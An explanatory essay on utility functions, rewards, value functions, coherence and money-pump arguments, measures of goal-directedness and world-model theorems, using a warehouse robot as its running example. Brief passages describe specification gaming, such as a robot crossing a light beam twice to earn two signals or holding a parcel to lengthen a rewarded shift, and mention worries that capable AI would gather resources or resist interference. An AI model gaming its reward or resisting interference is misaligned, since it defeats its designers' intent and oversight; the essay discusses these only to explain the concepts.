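# Utility functions, reward and intrinsic motivation: how goals guide the actions of artificial agents

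## What are goals, utility functions and rewards?

An artificial agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions that affect its surroundings. Examples include chess programs, robot vacuum cleaners and language models that edit software by issuing commands to a computer. Most of the vocabulary for describing an agent's goals comes from two fields. Decision theory, which developed in economics and philosophy, ranks outcomes with a utility function. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, scores the steps of an agent's behaviour with rewards. Writers often switch between the two vocabularies, and they use the word "reward" to mean several different things.

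A warehouse robot can illustrate the difference between goals, utility functions and rewards. The robot must carry parcels from the shelves to a depot. A sensor at the depot door sends the robot a 1 when a parcel arrives and a 0 at every other moment. The warehouse owner judges a shift by how many parcels reached the depot.

### The loop of observation and action

The robot works in a cycle. It receives an observation, such as a camera image and a battery reading, and updates its memory of what has happened so far. It then picks an action, such as turning left or closing the gripper. The warehouse changes in response, and the next observation arrives. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes the cycle with two functions:

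$$a_t = \pi(z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

Here $z_t$ is the agent's internal state at step $t$, $a_t$ is its action, $o_{t+1}$ is the resulting observation, and $SU$ is the rule that updates the internal state. The memory matters because a single observation is rarely enough to determine where the robot is. Two aisles with the same shelving produce the same camera image but may require opposite turns.

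The function $\pi$ is the **policy**, the rule an agent uses to turn what it has observed into an action. A programmer can write it by hand, for example "if the gripper holds a parcel, drive towards the depot; otherwise drive towards the nearest full shelf." A training procedure can also produce it, usually as a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Some policies give a probability for each action, and the agent then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

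A **world model** is what an agent uses to predict the results of its possible actions. For the robot, it might be a map of the warehouse and an estimate of how often each aisle is blocked. The robot can also run on the hand-written rule above, which doesn't include a world model.

### Utility and expected utility

A **utility function** gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The robot's utility function counts delivered parcels, so a shift that ends with ten parcels in the depot has utility 10. Since actions rarely guarantee their results, decision theory compares them by **expected utility**, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as an average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the act makes each of them:

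$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Suppose the robot must commit to one of two routes at the start of a shift. The short route is clear with probability 0.6, in which case the robot delivers ten parcels. With probability 0.4, a pallet blocks the way and it delivers none. On the long route, it always delivers five. The short route has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, compared with 5 for the long one, so a robot that maximises expected utility takes the short route.

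The calculation depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If the walker assigns 10 to a dry walk without the umbrella, 5 to a dry walk with it and 0 to getting wet, carrying it has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the outcomes are in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, 4.4 against 4. Using the number of parcels as the warehouse robot's utility therefore assumes that the tenth parcel is worth exactly as much as the first. An owner with five urgent orders and five that can wait might instead assign 8 to five parcels and 10 to ten, and would then want the robot to take the long route.

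Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives one way to assign such numbers. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability of the best outcome in a gamble between best and worst that is exactly as attractive as having that outcome for certain. If the owner is indifferent between five parcels for certain and an 80 per cent chance of ten with a 20 per cent chance of none, five parcels have utility 0.8.

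The end points 0 and 1 are a convention. Doubling every utility and adding 5 changes the two routes' scores from 6 and 5 to 17 and 15, and the short route still scores higher. Replacing $U$ with $aU + b$, where $a$ is positive, never changes which act ranks highest. A utility function is like a temperature scale, whose zero point and degree size are conventions, but on which the ratio between two intervals does not depend on them. Preferences that obey certain rationality axioms determine a utility function that is "unique up to positive affine transformation" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), which means that only $a$ and $b$ can vary. A utility of 17 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing one robot's 17 with another's requires a further assumption linking the two scales.

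It also follows that utility is not something an agent collects. The entry *utility function* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of an agent that assigns chocolate ice cream a higher utility than vanilla. The agent pursues the chocolate, and the number only represents how strongly it does so relative to the other things it pursues. The sensor's signal, by contrast, is a physical event, and a machine could in principle act to produce more of it.

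### Reward, return and value

A **reward** is a number assigned to one step of interaction. For the robot it is the sensor's signal, mostly 0 with an occasional 1. The **return** is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no fixed end, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also gives earlier rewards more weight. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma$ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Murphy also interprets $\gamma$ as reflecting an assumption that the interaction has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at the next step.

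In the warehouse, discounting can make the return rank plans differently from the owner's utility function, even when the sensor works perfectly. One plan might deliver a single parcel after 15 steps, while another delivers two parcels together after 100. The second is better by the owner's count, 2 to 1, but the first has the higher discounted return, about 0.86 to 0.73. Without discounting, the two rankings would agree on a shift of fixed length.

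Some texts define utility in terms of reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) defines the expected utility of an agent's situation as the expected discounted sum of its rewards, so "maximising utility" and "maximising return" mean the same thing. This definition is legitimate, but a reader who applies it to a text that defines utility as a count of parcels will misread that text.

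Rewards also cannot be rescaled as freely as utilities. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, but adding a constant to every step's reward can, if the agent's behaviour affects how long the task lasts. Suppose the robot's shift ends when the last parcel arrives, and an engineer adds 1 to each step's reward. Every extra minute in the aisles now raises the return, so the robot scores higher by holding on to the last parcel than by delivering it. Adding the constant once, to the total for the whole shift, would not have changed which behaviour is best.

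The **value function** gives the return to be expected from a situation onward, if the agent follows a given policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s, \pi\right]$$

In practice an agent has only an estimate of this quantity. A robot holding a parcel two metres from the depot and a robot with an empty gripper at the far wall both receive a reward of 0. The value function assigns a higher value to the first robot's state, because under any sensible policy that robot will trigger the sensor sooner. This value depends on the policy, and would drop if the policy turned the robot away from the depot door. In the warehouse, utility is the number of parcels, reward is the sensor's signal, and value is an estimate of the signals still to come.

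### Three roles of reward

In the standard textbook account, a single number serves three purposes, which is probably why people came to use one word for all three.

The first use of a reward function is to rank outcomes. A designer writes the function down, and together with a rule for adding up rewards, it determines which behaviour counts as better, even if no machine ever computes it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) studies reward with a designer called Alice and a learning agent called Bob, and separates how Alice thinks of a task from how she gets Bob to do it. The paper counts a reward function as expressing her task only if the value function it induces meets the task's constraints. Whether a suitable reward function always exists is a mathematical question about rankings and doesn't involve sensors.

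The second job is to give the agent information while it acts. Here reward is an input, like the camera image. This signal may not match the designer's intended ranking. If the sensor is a light beam across the doorway, a robot that carries one parcel in, out and in again produces two signals but only one delivery. *Foundations of Computational Agents* explains more generally that designers often cannot measure what they care about, such as a teacher's effectiveness, and must infer it from something observable, such as student ratings. An agent that optimises the measurement may then fail to optimise what the designers care about.

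The third job is to change the agent. During training, a learning algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the policy's parameters. Murphy writes this step as $\theta_t = \mathcal{A}(\theta_{t-1}, a_t, z_t, r_t)$, where $\theta$ denotes the parameters and $\mathcal{A}$ the algorithm. Typically, actions that preceded high rewards become more probable. The reward $r_t$ is an input to $\mathcal{A}$, but the formula does not require it to be an input to the policy.

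A system can have any one of these without the other two. For example, if someone unplugs the robot's sensor and loads a fixed route, only the ranking remains. The owner can still count parcels at the end of each day and rank Tuesday above Monday, but the robot receives no signal and its policy never changes.

With the sensor reconnected, the robot could follow a hand-written rule to back away from the door and fetch the next parcel when the signal is 1. If nobody scores shifts by the signal and no algorithm learns from it, the signal only triggers an action. A more elaborate robot could treat the signal as evidence. Murphy describes agents that start with a probability distribution over how often each option yields a reward and update it by Bayes' rule after every reward. A robot facing two depot doors could learn in this way that the left one jams, without any change to the program that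 does the updating.

Reward can be used for training alone, as when a foreman watches recordings of a robot's shift and presses a button whenever a run pleases him. Overnight, a computer matches the presses to the logs and adjusts the robot's policy, so the robot never receives the presses. If the foreman presses according to his mood, so that the same run gets a press on Monday but not on Tuesday, the presses don't reflect a consistent ranking of outcomes.

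Current practice with language models is often close to this last arrangement, except that a proper ranking replaces the foreman's moods. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes coding agents that receive a written specification but never see the tests that grade the requested behaviour. The reward gives partial credit for each requirement met, but falls to zero if any feature that worked before now fails. While it works, the agent has no grader or reference solution to consult, so it has to produce its own evidence that the program is right. The training procedure uses the reward afterwards. *Agent Lightning* (2025), a framework for training many kinds of agents, has the same separation in its data format, which takes the record of a finished run and attaches a reward to each call the agent made to its language model. In many practical settings, only the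 last of these rewards is available, and it scores the run as a whole.

When training stops, the policy can keep running without any reward. Whether such a robot then pursues parcels, signals or something else is a separate, disputed question.

### Targets, measures and the place of evaluation

The word "goal" can mean two things. One is a **target state**, a condition of the world that the agent's actions aim to bring about, such as "parcel 12 is in the depot". The other is a **measure of success**, a quantity used to judge how well things are going, such as the number of parcels delivered. A target state is either reached or not, and once the robot reaches it, there is nothing left to do. With a measure of success, delivering eleven parcels is better than delivering ten, and there may be no maximum.

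Turning a target into a measure is easy. Reinforcement learning does it with what Murphy calls a goal-conditioned problem, in which the reward is 1 if the current state matches the goal $g$ and 0 otherwise. A softer version scores how similar the state is to the goal, so the robot gets some reward for bringing parcel 12 closer to the depot. The conversion adds information, because a measure has to specify how much delay and how much risk of dropping the parcel are acceptable, and "parcel 12 is in the depot" specifies neither. A trained robot may also acquire targets from a measure. After training on the sensor's signal, its policy heads for the left-hand door because signals were frequent there. Places on the way, such as the end of aisle 4, are also targets, but only as means to reach another target. A target or a measure is a **functional goal** when it is present inside the agent and makes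 a causal difference to which action the agent takes. The owner's nightly tally is not a functional goal as long as the robot never receives it.

**External feedback** is an evaluation computed outside the agent and delivered to it, like the sensor's 1. **Internal evaluation** is one the agent computes itself, from its observations or its world model. Murphy describes both. In his opening diagram, the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with an internal goal, but in his account of the Markov decision process, the field's standard mathematical model, the environment sends the reward.

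Whether an evaluation is external or internal depends partly on where one draws the edge of the agent, which need not be the robot's casing. Under Holtman's convention, the physical sensors and motors belong to the environment and only the computing core is the agent, so a parcel sensor on the robot's own arm would still deliver external feedback. The distinction also depends on what the agent does with the input. If the robot's program treats the sensor's 1 as a score, the evaluation is external, but if it treats the same 1 as information that a parcel has arrived and then uses its own utility function to work out how good that is, the evaluation is internal. Internal evaluation can also happen earlier, because a robot with a world model and a utility function can score a delivery that it has only predicted, while the sensor cannot fire for a parcel that is still on the shelf.

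## Does an agent need a goal to act well?

A warehouse robot can deliver parcels by following a hand-written rule, without storing a score or target. The main reason to give it a functional goal is that something in the warehouse may change.

### Tables, reflexes and plans

The simplest policy is a table that lists one action for every situation. Suppose the warehouse has 20 stretches of aisle, each either clear or blocked by a pallet, and the robot can stand in any of 100 places with its gripper full or empty. There are $2^{20}$ patterns of pallets, about a million, so the table needs about 210 million entries. If the owner moves the depot, many entries become wrong and someone has to rewrite them. A robot with a map and the goal "parcel in the depot" needs the state of the 20 stretches, the depot's location and a method for searching the map for a route. After the move, it needs only the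 new location. It can also handle a pattern of pallets that nobody foresaw, because it works out its response when the pattern occurs.

This argument from generalisation is strong against lookup tables, but few real policies are lookup tables. A neural network covers millions of situations with far fewer parameters, and the rule "follow the right-hand wall until the depot door appears" covers many warehouses in one line. Either can cope with a new situation that resembles the old ones in the right respects. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks went further, proposing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action without explicit representations (recounted in Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025, *General agents contain world models*). Planning also takes time and computation, so reflexes may be the better choice in a warehouse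 that never changes. The argument from generalisation gives a reason to expect goals in agents that meet varied and unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't prove that every such agent has one.

A thermostat shows how little a functional goal requires. It stores a set point and turns the heater on when the room is colder than that. Changing the set point changes what the thermostat does, so the set point is a target that causally affects action. But the thermostat has no world model and only two actions. If someone opens a window, it keeps heating because it can't predict that closing the window would work better. The rule-following robot can take more actions but possibly has no stored target, because its program may represent the depot's position only as a left turn at the end of aisle 4. A planner predicts where each available route would lead and takes the one with the best predicted result.

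A planning robot and a reflex robot can behave alike for weeks, so testing whether a goal causes the behaviour requires changing something. The owner could move the depot and give the robot its new position. A planner should then change its routes at once from every part of the building, including places where it has never started before, while the reflex robot still turns left at aisle 4. An engineer could also change only the stored position of the depot. If the robot then drives to the false position, and finds its way round new obstacles to get there, it is using the stored position to steer. If its behaviour stays the same, the stored position is not guiding it. One such test is weak evidence, since a programmer can write a reflex to imitate any single adjustment. A long run of unrelated adjustments that all serve the same end is much harder to explain without a goal.

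### The money pump

Another argument is that inconsistent agents waste what they value, so an agent that avoids this waste must behave as if it had a utility function, no matter what it values.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 coin to swap what it holds for something it prefers. It begins with A and 10 coins. A trader offers C for A, and the agent pays to swap. The trader then offers B for C, and finally A for B, and the agent pays each time. It now holds A again but has only 7 coins, and each further cycle costs it 3 more. Philosophers call this a **money pump**. No utility function fits such preferences, since it would need $U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A)$, and no number is greater than itself.

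*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the best-known version in discussions of AI. A diner with circular preferences over pizza toppings pays a penny for the first swap, accepts the next two for free, and ends up a penny poorer with the original slice. However small the loss, the diner has followed what Yudkowsky calls a **dominated strategy**, meaning that another available strategy, here keeping the original slice, does strictly better.

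He extends the reasoning from orderings to quantities. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, a loss of 3 apples, because she valued an orange at 4 apples in the first trade but at only 2 or 3 in the others. To avoid such losses, an agent must trade at rates that an observer could describe with one consistent set of prices, and those prices act as utilities.

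Risk brings in probabilities. In a version of the Allais paradox, a famous experiment on choice under risk, most people prefer a certain \$1 million to a 90 per cent chance of \$5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of \$5 million to a 50 per cent chance of \$1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires

$$U(1\text{m}) > 0.9\,U(5\text{m})$$

and the second requires $0.45\,U(5\text{m}) > 0.5\,U(1\text{m})$, which is the reverse inequality. The second pair of gambles is simply the first pair played only if a coin lands tails. Yudkowsky turns this into a pump with a switch that selects the gamble and starts on the certain million. Before the toss, the player pays a penny to move the switch to the \$5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, the player pays another penny to move it back.

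Yudkowsky notes that a hospital administrator who saves as many lives as the budget allows will behave as if each life had a consistent price, but need not have any price in mind. He adds that avoiding dominated strategies doesn't determine what an agent should value. He also says that his demonstrations are not proofs, but points to harder theorems that he believes support the same conclusion.

An agent that knows about all three trades in advance can escape the pump, because it can see that the first leads back to A with fewer coins and refuse it. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a philosophical study of these cases, Gustafsson concedes that foresight blocks the standard pump, but he presents other versions that work against agents who look ahead. The more damaging objections concern what a utility function would show about an agent, and whether an agent needs one to avoid losses.

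### Every behaviour maximises something

Imagine a robot that lies on the warehouse floor and twitches. Daniel Dewey, a researcher on AI safety, gave a construction that supplies a utility function for any policy $\pi$, including this one. It assigns a number to each history $h$ of observations and actions:

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ would have taken} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

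The twitching robot always scores 1, and no policy can score more, so the robot maximises expected utility. But this utility function only restates the policy. Anyone who wants to use it to predict what the robot will do next must first consult the policy to work out the utilities.

The construction also covers the victim of the money pump, who may value a history in which it pays three coins and gets A back. Paying to end up where you started can be sensible. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and later pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited this traveller, who wanted to visit Paris and then to be at home.

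The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that if every behaviour maximises some utility function, and some behaviour is not goal-directed in the ordinary sense, then knowing that an agent maximises expected utility doesn't show that it is goal-directed. A machine that always picks the option labelled "A", for example, also maximises a utility function without being goal-directed in this sense. Shah was arguing against inferring that an agent is dangerous because it is coherent. The twitching robot is fully coherent, but it doesn't gather resources or resist interference, as many people worry a capable AI system would do in pursuit of some outcome.

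The argument is valid, and even a critical reply to it, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls it technically sound. But it depends on letting utility be a function of whole histories. If utility can depend only on the final state, meaning the item the agent holds and the number of its coins, and more coins are better, then going from A with 10 coins to A with 7 maximises no such utility function, and the money pump argument works again. This restriction is a substantial extra premise, because it rules out some ordinary aims, such as delivering parcels in the order customers paid for them, which no snapshot of the full depot can verify. Deriving goal-directed behaviour from coherence therefore requires a separate argument that the agent cares about outcomes of the right sort, which is most of what the derivation was meant to establish.

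### Agents that cannot compare everything

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step in the argument. *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) reviews the theorems that writers on AI safety have cited and finds none stating that agents risk pursuing dominated strategies unless they can be represented as expected-utility maximisers. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, derives a utility function from axioms about preferences and does not mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky cites as the real argument, does mention them, but it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

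The most important assumption here is completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley describes a third possibility, a **preferential gap**, and a test that distinguishes it from indifference, which is to improve one option slightly. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose the first if a dollar is added to it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may well still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. In that case they are not indifferent, because an indifferent person would now prefer the egg. An agent with such a gap has no utility function, since giving the egg and the album equal numbers would imply indifference, and giving them unequal numbers would imply a preference.

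Gaps in an agent's preferences also expose it to a money pump. The agent can take the egg with a dollar, or turn that down and choose between the album and the egg alone. It has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar. So it may turn down the first offer and then take the egg alone, which leaves it a dollar worse off than if it had accepted.

Thornley answers with a rule that an agent should never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that turned down the egg with the dollar must now take the album, which it doesn't mind doing. The rule never requires the agent to act against a strict preference, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must choose between Y and Z, and the rule forbids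 Y because Y is worse than X. If the agent preferred Y to Z, then Z would also be worse than X by transitivity, and an agent with foresight would never have turned down X for a choice between two worse options.

I would not describe this as free of cost, because the rule makes behaviour depend on the past.

 

Two agents with identical preferences can face the same choice between album and egg, yet the rule may allow them different options because only one of them once turned down the extra dollar. The protection also depends on the agent knowing which offers are coming. If offers arrive unannounced, an agent may turn down X and then find that every remaining option is worse than X, so the rule permits none of them. Thornley replies that the loss in such cases comes from ignorance, not defective preferences. That seems right as a judgement about rationality, but it is less reassuring as a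 prediction about machines that will face unannounced offers.

Even if Thornley is right, his agent still has goals. It prefers more dollars to fewer, plans ahead and avoids outcomes it ranks lower, but it has no single scale for comparing every pair of outcomes. His argument therefore counts against inferring that an agent has a utility function because it is competent, but leaves open whether competent agents need functional goals of a looser kind.

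### Pressure towards coherence

Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, accepts that coherence doesn't logically imply goal-directed behaviour. But she argues that logical implication is the wrong standard, because a consideration can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. She also argues that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs that actually produce an agent's behaviour, so an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits what it does.

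Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership at \$5 a week, upgrades to \$7 for added morning classes, and then accepts a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying \$6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes they can't attend. Although an observer can invent a utility function that ranks this sequence highest, the program is wasting money by its own standards if its internal machinery favours having a membership, getting a better one and saving money, but weighs them differently in each comparison. Grace sees three ways that waste could lead to change: the agent may revise its own preferences, its designers or the selection process behind it may favour more consistent versions, or consistent rivals may outcompete it.

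The appeal to internal preferences answers Dewey's construction, since a utility function that an observer makes up afterwards has no causal role in the agent. But it assumes that the agent contains something like preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* states that the arguments apply only to things with preferences that their own choices might thwart. A network that maps camera images to motor commands may have no such preferences. Coherence can't explain how goals would first arise in such a system, although it might explain how existing goals become sharper.

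To revise itself, an agent must also notice the conflict, treat it as a fault and be able to alter itself. Grace grants that it isn't clear whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. The agent in the money pump regarded each of its three trades as an improvement, so it would need some standard beyond those three preferences, such as a steady wish for coins, to count the whole cycle as a loss.

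Selection by designers looks stronger because it doesn't require the agent to notice anything, but its results depend largely on what the designers measure. If engineers keep the robots that deliver the most parcels per battery charge, robots that drive in circles will disappear, because that measure scores outcomes and circling scores badly. If engineers rewarded a particular dance instead, they would select just as efficiently for robots that dance, and those robots would be no less coherent.

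The last step in Grace's argument is that more coherent agents will usually be more goal-directed. She reasons that an agent that sometimes pushes for a result and sometimes against it changes the world less than one that pushes consistently in one direction, and that an agent that becomes more coherent will probably resemble its former self with fewer internal conflicts. For example, an agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring about one exact sequence of trades. This is plausible for agents that already care about things like balls and money. Grace offers it as a guess, and she notes that the pressure toward coherence has not been strong enough to make humans consistent on the Allais gambles.

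### Measuring goal-directedness

If every behaviour maximises some utility function, then a useful definition of "having a goal" must exclude some agents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a practical criterion called the **intentional stance**, under which an observer is justified in ascribing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do. For example, assuming that a chess program is trying to win lets a spectator predict its moves better than almost any other method would, whereas assuming that a falling stone is trying to reach the ground doesn't improve on predictions made from the law of gravity.

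MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares two predictions of an agent's choices. One treats every option as equally likely. The other treats the agent as pursuing a given utility function $U$ with some degree of competence $\beta$, and otherwise assumes as little as possible. For a single decision $d$ in a situation $s$, the second prediction is

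$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}$$

At $\beta = 0$ it is random, and as $\beta$ grows it concentrates on the best option. With $k$ options, the score is the improvement in predictive accuracy at the value of $\beta$ that fits best:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right]$$

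In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right, and the utility function is worth 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The mouse runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best fit is $\beta = \log 2$, which gives the same 80 per cent probability and an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing scores −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that never misses and 0 for one that runs at random. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the result, because halving $\beta$ compensates. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure depends only on how well the cheese explains the mouse's behaviour, whether the mouse seeks it or avoids it.

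Dewey's utility function depends on the agent's own actions, and every deterministic policy gets the measure's maximum score when $U$ is defined over those actions. MacDermott and colleagues can avoid this by requiring $U$ to depend on something else, such as where the cheese ends up. A policy then scores well only if some ranking of the possible outcomes predicts what it does. The measure is always 0 for a variable that the agent can't influence, so the twitching robot scores 0 for parcels because its twitches don't affect them.

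Two small experiments used a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. In the first, the researchers mixed more and more random moves into a good policy, and the score fell towards 0. In the second, they enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four and measured policies that were optimal for each version. The score for the true reward fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is deliberately pursuing the goal. When the researchers let the method search for a utility function, the score stayed high, because the agent was heading for the nearest goal squares and a goal covering only those squares explained its route better than the designers' goal.

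The choice of variables is also the measure's weak point. An investigator who doesn't think to include the cheese may find no goal in a mouse that cares only about cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point out that scoring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text would not be very insightful. The score also depends on the situations the agent encounters, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them to different places. The paper suggests that interventions might separate true goals, which keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change, from spurious ones that coincide with them only in familiar settings. And since the measure depends only on behaviour, it can't distinguish a planner from a reflex that produces the same behaviour, and even a thermostat can get the maximum score for room temperature.

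### World models in general agents

Richens and colleagues prove a theorem about what an agent must know if it can achieve many different goals. The theorem bears directly on Brooks's claim that intelligent behaviour is possible without a model.

The theorem's agent takes a goal and the history so far as input and returns an action. A goal can be a single target (such as "eventually reach the depot"), a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent must be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible policy. The environment must have at least two actions and finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and its transition probabilities must never change. The agent sees the full state and doesn't randomise.

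Under these assumptions, an outsider can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy alone. If $P$ is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, the recovered estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.10 when $n = 50$ and about 0.02 when $n = 1{,}000$. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can handle sufficiently deep goals at all.

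In the proof, the outsider offers the agent bets. Suppose a gate in the warehouse opens on 60 per cent of attempts, and the outsider wants to recover that number. The outsider gives the robot a goal with two branches: turn left now and then have the gate open at most $k$ times in ten attempts, or turn right now and then have it open more than $k$ times. The robot's first turn shows which branch it is more likely to achieve. For $k = 5$, an optimal robot turns right, because more than five openings have a probability of about 0.63. For $k = 6$, it turns left, because six or fewer have a probability of about 0.62. The outsider can infer from this switch that the gate's probability is near 0.6, and using more attempts makes the estimate more precise.

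Richens and colleagues also prove that long horizons are essential, because the behaviour of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach on the very next step need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. To test what happens when the theorem's main assumption fails, they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the recovered models. The models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth $n$.

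In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes two of the assumptions. Agents that randomise must still contain a model, although the guarantee now requires $\delta$ below one half and the recovered estimate is worse. The result also extends to agents that see only part of their environment's state, and a far smaller family of goals is enough.

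A world model doesn't give an agent a goal. In both papers the goal is supplied from outside, and the agent pursues whichever one it receives. The theorem doesn't cover what the agent would do without one. It also doesn't apply to an agent that is good at a single task, so a robot that only delivers parcels may get by with reflexes. Richens and colleagues add that they prove the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A gigantic table with a good action for every history and every goal would also satisfy the theorem, and the outsider could extract the gate's probability from it with the same bets. But the theorem does show that an agent can't become competent at many long tasks without acquiring the information a planner would need.

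### Utilities fitted to language models

Language models allow a more direct approach, since researchers can simply ask them to choose. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented models with pairs from a set of 500 written outcomes and asked which of the two each model preferred. They then fitted a utility to every outcome $x$, with a mean $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$ to allow for wavering answers, so that

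$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit improved as models became more capable.

Dewey's construction doesn't explain this result away. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and a thousand fitted numbers could not predict most of the choices unless the choices had a good deal of structure. But a forced choice hides preferential gaps. A model that can't rank the egg against the album still has to name one, and its answer counts as a preference or a near tie. Thornley's test, adding a dollar to one side and asking again, would help to tell a gap from a near tie.

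The answers may also depend on how a question is presented. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested surveys of language models' cultural values and found that the results varied a great deal with the format of the questions. A model that names the outcome with the highest fitted utility when asked might also never use the ranking its answers imply when it works on a long task. The depot test from the warehouse applies here too. Researchers would have to change the fitted preference, by further training or by altering the model's internal state, and see whether the model's conduct changes to match in tasks that never mention the preference.

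## How can a goal select actions when no reward arrives?

A ranking of outcomes affects what an agent does only if some mechanism connects it to the agent's choices. The most direct mechanism is planning, which requires no reward signal. A planner proposes several courses of action, uses its world model to predict where each could lead, scores the predicted outcomes with its utility function, and takes the course with the highest expected score.

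### A fork in the warehouse

Suppose the warehouse robot is holding a fragile parcel and must choose between two routes. The short route crosses a rough loading bay. It delivers the parcel on time with probability 0.8 and otherwise ruins it. The long route is smoother but slow, so it delivers the parcel late with probability 0.95 and otherwise ruins it. The owner assigns a utility of 1 to a parcel that arrives on time, 0.7 to a late one and 0 to a ruined one:

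$$EU(\text{short}) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.80$$
$$EU(\text{long}) = 0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.665$$

The robot takes the short route. The owner then starts shipping antiques and lowers the utility of a ruined parcel to −1:

$$EU(\text{short}) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.60$$
$$EU(\text{long}) = 0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.615$$

Now the robot takes the long route. The switch happens at −0.9, where the two routes score the same. Only one stored number has changed. The robot has the same map and probabilities, it hasn't driven either route in the meantime, and no learning algorithm has run.

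The robot still depends on observations. If it sees water on the floor of the loading bay and lowers its estimate for the short route from 0.8 to 0.6, the long route has the higher expected utility, 0.665 to 0.60, even with the original utilities. The water changes only the robot's prediction.

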